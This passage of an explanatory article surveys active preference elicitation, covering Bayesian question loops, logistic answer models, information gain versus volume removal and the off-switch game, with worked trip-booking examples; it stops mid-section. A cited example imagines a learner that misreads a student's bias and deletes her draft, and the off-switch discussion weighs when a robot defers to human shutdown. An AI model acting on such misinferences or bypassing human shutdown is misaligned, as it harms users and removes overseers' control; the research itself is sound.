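# Active preference elicitation: how a learner chooses questions about what people want, and how learner and human model each other

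## What a learner that asks about preferences does

In active preference elicitation, a learning system chooses questions to ask a person so that it becomes less uncertain about what that person wants. The person may be a patient weighing medical tests, the owner of a household robot, or someone who has typed a vague request to a chatbot. The *objective* is what the person wants, expressed as a reward or utility function that assigns a number to each possible outcome. The learner does not know this function. A *clarifying question* is any query the learner puts to the person to find out about the objective, whether it offers two options or invites a free reply. The practice is called "active" because the learner picks its questions instead of learning from whatever data arrive, so it needs a way to work out which question would help.

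Suppose an assistant has to book a traveller on either a train or a flight. From past bookings, it estimates a probability of 0.5 that the traveller cares most about price, 0.25 that they care most about speed, and 0.25 that they care most about emissions. The utility of each booking depends on which of these matters most to the traveller.

| | Price matters most (0.5) | Speed matters most (0.25) | Emissions matter most (0.25) | Average |
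|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 8 | 2 | 9 | 6.75 |
| Flight | 5 | 9 | 1 | 5.00 |

If the assistant has to book immediately, the train is the better choice on average, but one traveller in four gets 2 from it instead of the 9 the flight would have given.

### Why leave the objective open

Engineers usually give an automated system an objective and let it optimise. This goes wrong when the objective leaves something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who values many attributes and a robot whose objective includes only some of them, while all the attributes compete for limited resources. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because any resource still spent on it could have raised an included one. Similarly, an assistant told only to minimise the fare would book an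 overnight bus with four changes if that were cheapest. They also prove that, under certain conditions on the person's utility and the resource limits, the person's utility ends up below any given level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. In their example, a content recommender optimises advertising revenue and quality of engagement but ignores diversity and community well-being, and total utility rises for a while before falling.

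In the same model, a person who replaces the objective at regular intervals, based on how things are going, can end up better off. This supports interaction in general, but the person does all the revising and no learner chooses a question. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, object to leaving this work to someone who has already struggled to convey what matters. Their robot works out which features of the task the person's earlier input left unclear, asks about those features and explains what each question is about. In simulation, targeting questions this way beat a standard method of active preference learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each helped the robot recover the objective, and they helped more together.

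Uncertainty about the objective does not by itself change what an assistant should do. An assistant that can learn nothing more about the traveller should book the train, just as it would if given a fixed objective that valued the train at 6.75 and the flight at 5. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from this equivalence and shows that it fails when the person's behaviour carries evidence about the objective. In the game, a robot can carry out an action, switch itself off for a utility of zero, or announce the action and let a human decide whether to stop it. Suppose the action is worth 4 to the human with probability 0.75 and −8 with probability 0.25. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. A human who knows which case holds will stop the action when it is bad, so deferring to the human is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3 on average. A robot that already knew the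 action was good would gain nothing by deferring.

The argument depends on the human choosing well. If the human in this example makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth 3 − 5*e*, which is better than acting only while *e* is below 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a smoother model, in which people err less when more is at stake, and find a similar boundary. The case for deferring weakens as the robot becomes more certain and the human more error-prone. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Asking a question is useful for the same reason as leaving the switch within reach, and under the same conditions. The learner must have something to learn, and the answer must be a reasonable guide to what the person wants.

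Common methods of training chatbots discourage them from asking questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's replies and the model is trained to produce replies that earn high ratings. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, observe that rating single replies discourages a model from asking clarifying questions or hedging. They favour *assistance games*, in which a human and an assistant share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. Earlier work had solved such games only with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. A simulated player working alone completed about 71% of a house in 200 building actions. With the assistant, the pair completed about 80% and the player needed 158 actions.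 Human players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant. So a system can be useful while considering a very large number of possible goals, though this one learned by watching what the player placed and broke and did not ask questions in words.

### The question loop

The learner's *belief* is its probability distribution over possible objectives: the *prior* before an answer, the *posterior* after it. The learner starts from a prior, chooses a question, receives an answer, updates the belief, and then either asks again or acts. To update, it needs an *answer model*, an assumption about how likely each answer is, given the question and the objective. Bayes' rule then fixes the posterior:

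P(objective | answer) = P(answer | objective) × P(objective) ÷ P(answer)

The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all the objectives, and it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the assistant asks "Is price what matters most?" and assumes that the traveller will answer correctly 90% of the time, whichever of the three matters most. The traveller answers yes. For price, the prior of 0.5 times the 0.9 chance of a yes gives 0.45. For speed and emissions, the prior of 0.25 times the 0.1 chance of a mistaken yes gives 0.025 each. The three products add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives a posterior of 0.9 for price, 0.05 for speed and 0.05 for emissions. The assistant uses this posterior as the prior for its next question.

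*Entropy* measures how uncertain a belief is, with zero meaning complete certainty. Its value in bits is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over the probabilities *p*. Price contributes 0.5 × 1, and speed and emissions contribute 0.25 × 2 each, so the assistant begins with 1.5 bits. If travellers never erred, the assistant would also need 1.5 questions on average by asking about price first, which would settle the matter half the time, and about speed only after a no. After the yes from the less reliable traveller, the entropy is about 0.57 bits.

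An answer can reduce entropy without changing what the learner does. After the person answers yes, the train's average utility rises to 7.75 and the flight's stays at 5, so the assistant books the train, as it would have done without asking. Researchers therefore score questions either by *expected information gain*, the average reduction in entropy that the answer will bring, or by *value of information*, the average improvement in the eventual decision.

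Language models can now run the whole loop in ordinary words. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model proposes sentences describing what the user may intend and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The system asks a question only if it predicts that the answer will improve the result by more than the penalty for asking. On a benchmark of household tasks with simulated users (programs that answer in place of people), it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than a policy of always asking. In a separate question-answering test where users could easily correct a wrong answer, the system often found no advantage in asking first, since a correction also reveals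 what the user meant.

The trip assistant has only three objectives to tell apart. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a lower bound on the number of bits a designer would have to convey to make a fixed, outcome-based objective safe for a very capable agent to pursue. The bound grows with the number of bits needed to single out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome proves unattainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest terabytes for each outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit, so no interview held in advance could supply that much information.

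However, the bound rests on the strong assumption that the agent can infer nothing from the value of one outcome about the value of others, except perhaps a cluster of similar ones. Real preferences are more regular, so a traveller who says they care about price has ranked thousands of itineraries with one answer. Marklund and colleagues suggest, as one possible remedy, that the agent ask the designer questions while it works, but they leave open when that would be enough.

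### From decision analysis to adaptive questioning

The loop comes from decision analysis, the discipline of advising people on choices under uncertainty. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied its basic question, the standard gamble, in the 1940s. A person chooses between an outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The *p* at which the person is indifferent is the utility of the outcome. Finding it takes a series of questions for every outcome, and people tire and contradict themselves. In 1966 Ronald Howard published a theory of what a piece of information is worth to a decision-maker. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) combined the two ideas in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*. They treated a patient's utility function as a random variable, with a prior estimated from earlier patients.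 Their program computes the best strategy under the current belief and stops if the expected loss from following it is small enough; otherwise it asks the question with the highest value of information. For the trip, the expected loss is 0.25 × 7 = 1.75 at the start and 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 after the yes. They tested the program on the utility functions of 51 pregnant women considering prenatal tests, in a model with 108 outcomes. It needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average under a loose stopping rule, depending on the mother's age, and 5.9 to 9.0 under a strict one. The average loss was at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but one case lost 0.28 under the loose rule. The answers came from utilities recorded in an earlier study, so the test could not show how women would cope with the questions in a live interview.

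In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) allowed for mistaken answers, added a penalty for each question, and treated the whole interview as a single planning problem. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models step-by-step decisions when part of the situation is hidden.) In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier instead chose questions to shrink the worst-case loss, a criterion that needs no probabilities. The train's worst case is a loss of 7, when speed matters most, and the flight's is a loss of 8, when emissions matter most, so the assistant would again book the train.

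### Recursion over time, within the person and between minds

A calculation is recursive when it contains a smaller or later version of itself. Preference elicitation is recursive over time, because each question prepares for the ones after it. It is also recursive within the person, who has to predict their own future choices, and between the person and the learner when each models the other.

Boutilier gives an example of recursion over time in which no single question is worth asking but a sequence of questions is. Six outcomes are arranged in a ring, and the user loves two neighbouring ones, but the learner does not know which two. Each of six risky decisions leads, at even odds, to one of two neighbouring outcomes, and a seventh decision guarantees a safe outcome worth about 0.75. A risky decision is worth about 0.35 if chosen blindly and about 0.95 if it is the right one. If the learner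 asks about one outcome and hears that the user loves it, two pairs remain possible, and the best risky decision is worth about 0.73, just less than the safe one. A second answer can identify the pair. A learner that makes a *myopic choice*, treating each question as if it were the last, asks nothing and takes the safe outcome. To recognise the benefit of the sequence, a learner has to value the first question by what it could ask and decide afterwards.

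A person's own planning is recursive because the value of an action now depends on what they will do later. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model people who discount a reward *d* days away by a factor of 1/(1 + *d*). Such a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and changes their mind when the thirtieth day comes. In one example, Alice and Beth both want to eat at a vegetarian café. Alice, who is "naive" about her future choices, takes the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and gives in. Beth, who is "sophisticated", foresees that she would give in too and takes a longer route. Both patterns are common. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) cites people who keep putting off a task because they believe they will get to it soon, and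 people who lock themselves into savings plans that are costly to change.

A learner that ignores this kind of recursion can infer the wrong objective. After an agent had chosen doughnuts in two episodes out of three, Evans and colleagues' model still assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, while a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Those models learned from observed choices, but answers to questions have the same weakness. A traveller who says she would happily take the 5 a.m. train is predicting her own behaviour and may be wrong.

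The answer model becomes recursive when people's answers depend on what they believe about the learner. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) sets out an assistance game in which both sides know the prior, so the human can work out what the robot believes after every move. The robot's update depends on the human's whole policy, which includes what the human would have done under every other objective. Few travellers know an assistant's prior, but they do guess at its purposes. Suppose travellers who care most about price suspect that a yes will get them the overnight bus, and so say yes only 60% of the time. Under the original answer model, a no lowers the probability that price matters most to 0.1. An assistant that anticipates the suspicion lowers it only to about 0.31. To anticipate it, the assistant needs a *nested model*, a model of the traveller that contains the traveller's model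 of the assistant. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, reports an argument from research on human–computer interaction that mutual understanding between people and AI requires models at least this deep.

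## How the learner models a person's answers

When the trip assistant asked whether price mattered most, it assumed that the traveller would answer correctly 90% of the time. A fixed error rate is crude because people rarely choose an option they would hate, but often err between two that suit them almost equally well. Most systems therefore assume that mistakes are more likely when the options are closer in utility.

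### The logistic model

For a choice between options A and B, the standard formula is

P(person chooses A) = exp(β × U(A)) ÷ [exp(β × U(A)) + exp(β × U(B))]

Here U(A) is the utility of A under a given objective, and β, the *rationality coefficient*, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either option, and at very high β they almost always pick the better one. The formula simplifies to 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (U(A) − U(B)))), the logistic curve, so only the difference in utility matters. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, and AI researchers often call it Boltzmann rationality. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces current methods that train language models on people's comparisons back to Daniel McFadden's 1974 work on consumer choice.

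Suppose the assistant shows the traveller the train and the flight, which have the utilities given earlier, and the traveller picks the flight. The effect on the assistant's belief depends heavily on β.

| | Price matters most | Speed matters most | Emissions matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Chance of picking the flight, β = 1 | 0.047 | 0.999 | <0.001 |
| Posterior, β = 1 | 0.087 | 0.913 | <0.001 |
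| Chance of picking the flight, β = 0.1 | 0.426 | 0.668 | 0.310 |
| Posterior, β = 0.1 | 0.465 | 0.365 | 0.169 |

With β = 1, the assistant becomes fairly sure that speed matters most and books the flight. With β = 0.1, it still thinks price is most likely to matter most. The train averages 5.98 and the flight 5.78, so the assistant books the train, even though the person has just chosen the flight.

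Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the model's exponential form from a person who settles for an option that is good enough. If the learner knows only how far this person falls short of the best option on average, the logistic model adds the fewest further assumptions about which options they pick. Under this model, errors also help reveal how strong a preference is, because a person who picks the train 95% of the time has a wider gap in utility than one who picks it 60% of the time. Someone who never erred would reveal only which option was better. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reports that when people are still learning to act well, their behaviour generally reveals only the action they prefer in each situation, unless the learner makes a stronger assumption such as Boltzmann rationality. The same paper objects that Boltzmann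 rationality is psychologically odd, since a person would have to estimate every option's value perfectly to err in exactly the proportions the model predicts.

Many studies set β to 1 or another convenient constant. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimate it instead. They give the person an objective the learner already knows, ask for answers that serve it, and find the β that best fits those answers. In simulation, a learner that estimated β from four such objectives, with five questions each, got results close to those of a learner given the true value. Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. When a person makes a mistake, the model's probability for that answer under the true objective falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If there are no mistakes, the true objective stays among the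 best-fitting ones at any β.

Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing a low β when in doubt, but their argument assumes a uniform prior. In the trip example, the assistant would have booked the flight even at β = 0.1 if it had begun with equal probabilities. It chose otherwise because its prior favoured price. With a prior like that, a guess that is too low can keep a correct answer from changing the learner's decision.

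### What different questions reveal and cost

A choice between two options is only one way to ask.

| Question | Trip example | What the answer reveals | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | "This train or this flight?" | Which of two outcomes is better | Each answer conveys at most one bit |
| Demonstration | "Book one trip yourself while I watch." | The chosen trip beats the alternatives the traveller had in mind | The task may be hard, and the learner has to guess the alternatives |
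| Naming the feature | "Was it the fare or the departure time?" | What drove a choice | People need some insight into their reasons |
| Candidate reward functions | "Which of these scoring rules should I use?" | Which rule leads to better trips | People have to foresee what each rule will do |
| Open answer | "What matters to you on this trip?" | Possibly a great deal | The learner has to work out which trips fit the words |

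Jeon and colleagues show that one formula can cover all of these except naming the feature. The learner specifies the set of answers the person could have given and the outcomes that each answer stands for. The probability of an answer rises exponentially with β times the average utility of those outcomes. For a demonstration, the set contains everything the person could have done. For an open answer, it contains the sentences they could have said, and "nothing before seven" stands for all trips that leave at seven or later. People also choose their words with the listener in mind, which a later section covers. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this formula for demonstrations, comparisons and corrections.

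Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot crossing a room that has a rug. If two paths both reach the goal and the person picks the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns about the rug but not the goal. It learns about both from a demonstration, because the person could have walked somewhere else entirely. But the learner never sees which alternatives the person considered in a demonstration, and may get them wrong. For example, if a traveller has never heard of the night ferry, an assistant that assumes she considered it will conclude that she dislikes ferries.

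In the environments they tested, demonstrations were most informative at first, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning later. Ghosal and colleagues found that this order depends on how well people perform. When β was low, comparisons were more informative from the start, even when people were equally reliable at both. Demonstrations can also mislead when people don't want a machine to act like them. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) cite their earlier finding that people think they want a self-driving car that drives like them but actually prefer a more cautious one.

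Basu and colleagues ask the person to compare two options and then to say which feature was most responsible for the preference. In their model, the probability of naming a feature grows exponentially with the product of its importance to the person and the difference between the options on that feature. A traveller who hardly cares about money is therefore unlikely to name the fare, even if the fares differ greatly. In simulated driving tasks with seven features, the combined questions identified the true objective faster than comparisons alone. People in a laboratory study preferred the driving style that the car learned from the combined questions.

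In a pilot with a few users, the average β for comparisons was 1.6 when people only answered comparisons and 5.65 when they also named a feature. Thinking about reasons may have helped, and the users thought it did. However, the combined method also favoured comparisons between options that differed on only a few features. Those are easier to judge, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed to the higher β.

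People may also reply "I don't know". Basu and colleagues predict this reply when all the features contribute about equally to the difference between two options, and their learner avoids questions likely to draw it. If the person gives this reply anyway, the learner updates on the comparison alone. This ignores some evidence, since under their model the reply suggests that no feature dominates.

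In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026), thirteen people compared 40 pairs of game-controller vibrations and rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5. The learner used a bell-curve version of the logistic model and assumed more noise in answers given with less confidence. When two vibrations differed by one unit of utility, it predicted that people would choose the better one about 54% of the time at the lowest confidence rating, 72% at the middle rating and almost always at the highest. Zhang and colleagues used comparisons instead of scores because people lack a stable scale for scoring, so a vibration scored 5 early in a session may be scored 3 later.

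Choosing among candidate reward functions suits designers who write down what a system should pursue. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating a written reward function as evidence about the true objective, because its author had only certain situations in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a series of questions. In its example, a shopper would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts a scoring rule until it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants, but she doesn't notice that the rule ignores whether a flight is overnight, so the next time she uses it, it books an overnight flight.

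Their method would offer her two rules that both ignore layovers, one leading to an $8 daytime flight and the other to a $6 overnight flight. She wants the $7 flight more than either, but by picking the rule that leads to the $8 flight she shows that she dislikes flying overnight. Asking for her best rule could not have revealed this. In simulated tests with 20 features, the full set of rules was better on the first question, but after as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small sets led to better decisions in new situations. Mindermann and colleagues ran no user study, and when they compared set sizes they assumed that people judge a long list as accurately as a short one.

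Effort is harder to measure than information. Merker and colleagues studied a robot that asks pairwise questions about features that earlier teaching left unclear. They compared workload ratings from people who answered these questions with ratings from another group who guided a robot arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 out of 100 for answering questions and 31.7 for guiding the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 for questions and 24.2 for guiding, but with 12 people in each group, this difference was not statistically significant. *Beyond Labels* (2026) proposes dividing the expected information from a question by the time or effort it takes, which must be estimated for every question format.

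### People who plan imperfectly

The logistic model treats mistakes as random, but many mistakes lean in one direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A learner that treats this as random noise cannot tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier or later. A learner that assumes the wrong bias may do worse. If it attributes the student's late nights to a craving for immediate pleasure, it might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

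Evans and colleagues keep the exponential formula but change the utilities in it. The value of a step includes the value of whatever the person expects to do next, so each choice depends on a prediction of later choices. A naive person predicts those choices from how the delays look today, while a sophisticated person predicts them from how the delays will look when the time comes.

Their café example has two doughnut shops. Suppose a doughnut is worth 5 and a café meal 12, and people divide the value of anything *d* minutes away by 1 + *d*. The nearer doughnut shop is two minutes away. The direct route to the café takes five minutes and passes the other shop after three, while a detour takes six. At the start, the café by the direct route is worth 12/6 = 2 and the nearer doughnut 5/3 ≈ 1.67, so Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café. At the second shop, the doughnut is worth 5 and the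 café, two minutes further on, only 12/3 = 4, so she stops for a doughnut. Beth, who is sophisticated, foresees that she would stop there too. She values the direct route at 5/4 = 1.25, because it would end in a doughnut, and the detour at 12/7 ≈ 1.71, so she takes the detour.

A learner that sees only Alice's walk can explain it in several ways. If she is naive, the café must be worth between two and three times as much to her as a doughnut, because she would have gone to the nearer shop if it were worth less and walked on if it were worth more. If she did not know that the nearer shop was open, she may have wanted a doughnut all along. She may also prefer the second shop's doughnuts. Beth's detour is just as ambiguous, because it passes a noodle shop. If the shop is closed and she did not know it, she may have wanted noodles.

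When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain such walks, they cited false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the researchers' model also ranked these explanations higher. In the case with three episodes, 54% of 50 people thought the agent preferred the café, close to the model's probability of 0.59. This agreement shows that the model's inferences are similar to people's, but not that either are correct, since the agent was fictional and had no preferences to check against.

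Bias can even help a learner that models it correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whichever of two rewards they prefer, so the learner can't tell from their behaviour which one it is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they prefer, which lets the learner infer their preference.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

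A learner that does not know how a person plans cannot work out both the planning and the objective from behaviour alone, however much it observes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They define a *planner* as any function that turns a reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, even if it does so by ignoring the reward and always producing the same behaviour.

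A traveller who always books the train may like trains and choose well, hate trains and always choose the worst option, or have no preferences and book trains by reflex. All three explanations predict the same bookings, so further observation cannot show which is right, and a learner that picks the wrong one may serve her very badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, does not resolve this ambiguity. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function together. Given a program for the traveller's behaviour, a few extra lines turn it into the reflex account, or into an account in which she values whatever she does. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost no length, so "likes trains and chooses well" and "hates trains and chooses badly"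 are about equally simple. They conjecture that a realistic account is longer, because it has to specify which biases she has and how strong they are. They support this with evidence that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person.

Asking a person what she wants does not settle what she prefers, because her answer is also behaviour that the learner has to interpret. A person who always says the opposite of what she means would say "I like trains" if she disliked them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that asking people how rational they are does not solve this problem either, because their reports change with details like the order of the questions.

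Economics has a version of this problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone do not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discounting of the future. A researcher may still recover the beliefs if the rewards can be treated as known, as with a player serving in a game, who presumably wants to win it.

The learner has to assume something that behaviour cannot confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and observe that people must share many of them, since they often agree about what others want. Shah and colleagues tested three: that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, that the person is close to optimal, and that the learner knows the objective in some tasks. The first is not enough on its own, because the same behaviour also fits a person who consistently minimises the opposite reward.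 They paired it with each of the others and trained a neural network to imitate the planning of twelve kinds of simulated agent, most of them biased or noisy.

When the learner was given some known objectives, the rewards it inferred led to 89.5% of the best possible reward on average. Starting the network as a near-optimal planner gave about 86%. With neither, training the planner and the rewards together gave 2.6%. Yet this last version was the best at predicting what the agents would do, with 72% accuracy for the optimal agent against roughly 60–64% for the other versions of the network. A learner can therefore predict a person's actions well without correctly inferring what they want.

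A simple assumption about how the agent plans can work better than a flexible model, such as the neural network, if the assumption is nearly right. When the agent was optimal, a learner with an exact planner obtained 98% of the reward, about ten percentage points more than the versions that had to learn how the agent planned.

Ghosal and colleagues' calibration questions rest on the third assumption because the questions start from a known objective. Calibration works only if people make similar mistakes when they pursue an objective they were given and when they pursue their own. Ghosal and colleagues also found that fitting β improved inference when people had systematic biases that the logistic model does not describe.

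### Questions aimed at what earlier teaching missed

Using a single β also means assuming that people attend to everything that matters to them. Merker and colleagues drop this assumption by giving each feature its own coefficient in each question. A coefficient of zero means the feature has no influence on the answer.

Their robot starts from demonstrations and sorts the features into those the person taught well, those the person neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it inferred about the neglected features, and assumes that the irrelevant ones hardly matter. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so when the robot searches for informative questions, it finds ones about those features. The robot can also name a neglected feature and ask the person to focus on it, in which case it sets the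 coefficients of all other features to zero.

In simulation, a robot arm carried a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop, and the demonstrations neglected one or two of four relevant features. Merker and colleagues compared their method with random questions, standard active learning and several partial versions of the method. Averaged over 20 cases, the corrected prior earned 13.0% more reward than standard active learning after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, so much of the gain came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected ones. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the requests to focus helped at first, but performance then declined because the answers gave no information about how to weigh that feature against the others.

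In the user study, 12 people each worked with and without the corrected prior and with and without the request to focus. After ten questions per task, the corrected prior alone had helped about as much as the request alone. The request also made questions easier to answer and lowered the average workload rating from about 25 to 17 out of 100, although participants did not significantly prefer it. The conditions were favourable because the experimenters told participants what the robot should take into account, supplied simulated demonstrations, and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features.

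Setting coefficients to zero also makes the strong assumption that the person ignores every other feature. Suppose one train is cheaper, which adds 2 to its value for a traveller, but leaves earlier, which subtracts 3. With β = 1 for both features, she picks it 27% of the time. If she thinks only about departure time, as the assistant has asked, she picks it 5% of the time. If she keeps the fare in mind anyway and picks the cheaper train, the assistant will take this as strong evidence that she does not mind leaving early. Some participants found the instruction awkward. One was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest, and another liked balancing the features without help. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they have not tested when or how fast to do so.

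## How candidate questions are scored

Many systems put little effort into choosing what to ask. In *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026), Quadt, Čule and colleagues reviewed about twenty programs that search for good designs while asking the user to judge examples. Most picked their questions at random, showed a varied selection of designs, or always asked about the current favourites. A more careful learner scores the candidate questions before asking one. For each question, it works out how its belief about what the user wants would change after each possible answer, then averages the benefit of those changes, weighted by how likely each answer is. Researchers disagree about what should count as a benefit.

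### Two ways to calculate information gain

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed expected information gain in 1956, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, for experiments that aim at knowledge and not at a decision. For a clarifying question, the formula is

expected information gain = H(objective) − average of H(objective | answer)

where H stands for entropy. Suppose the traveller always answers truthfully. The assistant starts with 1.5 bits of uncertainty. If it asks whether price matters most, it hears yes half the time and has no uncertainty left. The other half of the time it hears no, and speed and emissions are then equally likely, which leaves 1 bit. The average remaining is 0.5 bits, so the question gains 1 bit. If the assistant asks about speed instead, a yes again settles everything, but it comes only a quarter of the time. A no leaves price with a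 probability of 2/3 and emissions with 1/3, or 0.92 bits. The question gains 0.81 bits.

The same quantity has a second form, which starts from the answer:

expected information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | objective)

Both forms equal the *mutual information* between the objective and the answer, which is the average of log₂ [P(objective, answer) ÷ (P(objective) × P(answer))]. Replacing P(objective, answer) with P(objective | answer) × P(answer) cancels P(answer) and gives the first form. Replacing it with P(answer | objective) × P(objective) cancels P(objective) and gives the second.

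In the second form, the first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer, and the second is the noise that would remain even if the learner knew the objective. For the traveller who answers correctly 90% of the time, the assistant expects a yes to the price question with probability 0.5, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Of that, 0.47 bits come from the traveller's mistakes, so the assistant gains 0.53 bits from the question. The first form gives the same result. The belief has 0.57 bits of entropy after a yes and 1.37 after a no, an average of 0.97, which is 0.53 less than the 1.5 bits before the question.

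The second form is usually easier to compute. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) points out that it needs only entropies over answers, of which there may be just two, even when the objective has infinitely many parameters. A learner can sample objectives from its belief and calculate how likely each answer is under each one. It then subtracts the average entropy of these predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. The score is high when each objective makes one answer very likely but different objectives make different answers likely, so the paper calls the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, 2026) uses BALD to choose which causal links to ask experts about. A later section covers attempts to estimate the same quantity with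 language models.

### Volume removal and the question between identical options

Robots that learn from comparisons have often used a different score, *volume removal*. Think of the belief as one unit of weight spread over the possible objectives. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability of the answer under that objective, then rescales the total to 1. Volume removal is the weight that the learner expects to lose before the rescaling:

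expected volume removed = sum over answers of P(answer) × (1 − P(answer))

With two possible answers, this score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when both are equally likely. It is low for questions with predictable answers, which teach the learner little, but it doesn't account for why an answer is hard to predict.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that a question between identical options always gets the maximum volume-removal score. Suppose the assistant asks the traveller to choose between two trains with the same fare, times and emissions. She picks at random, whatever she cares about. Either answer halves the weight of every objective, which removes half the volume, and rescaling then restores the belief the assistant started with. This question scores 0.5, the same as the truthful price question and more than the speed question, which scores 0.375. Yet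 the question about identical trains has zero information gain, because the answer has 1 bit of uncertainty and all of it is noise.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in practice because, as Bıyık and colleagues explain, the search for the best question tends to get stuck at a local optimum before it finds the useless global one. Even then, the method can produce questions that people struggle to answer. In their example, a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate offers a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. This splits the range of possible speeds in half, but nobody can tell the two apart.

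Information gain needs no extra term to penalise questions that are hard to answer, as long as the answer model treats close choices as noisy. Suppose the assistant asks the traveller to choose between the original train and flight, using the logistic model. With β = 1, the answer has 0.85 bits of uncertainty, of which 0.14 is noise, so the gain is 0.71 bits. With β = 0.1, the uncertainty rises to 0.99 bits, but 0.94 of that is noise, so the gain falls to 0.05 bits.

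Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated environments, including a driving task and a robot that tosses objects into baskets, using 100 randomly chosen reward functions. Information gain led to faster learning in all four. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes when answering its questions, especially the early ones. Adding an "about equal" answer kept identical options from scoring highest under volume removal, but information gain still did better.

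They recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions, half from each method, in a random order and without knowing which method each question came from. People rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they could not tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour the system had learned from the information-gain questions. The researchers did not compare learned behaviours on the robot arm. They had also asked participants to rank the features beforehand to keep their preferences consistent, so answers in everyday use may be noisier. The scores will also be inaccurate if the answer model is wrong about which choices people find easy.

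### Value of information

Value of information counts only the improvement in the decision:

value of information = average of (best expected utility after the answer) − best expected utility now

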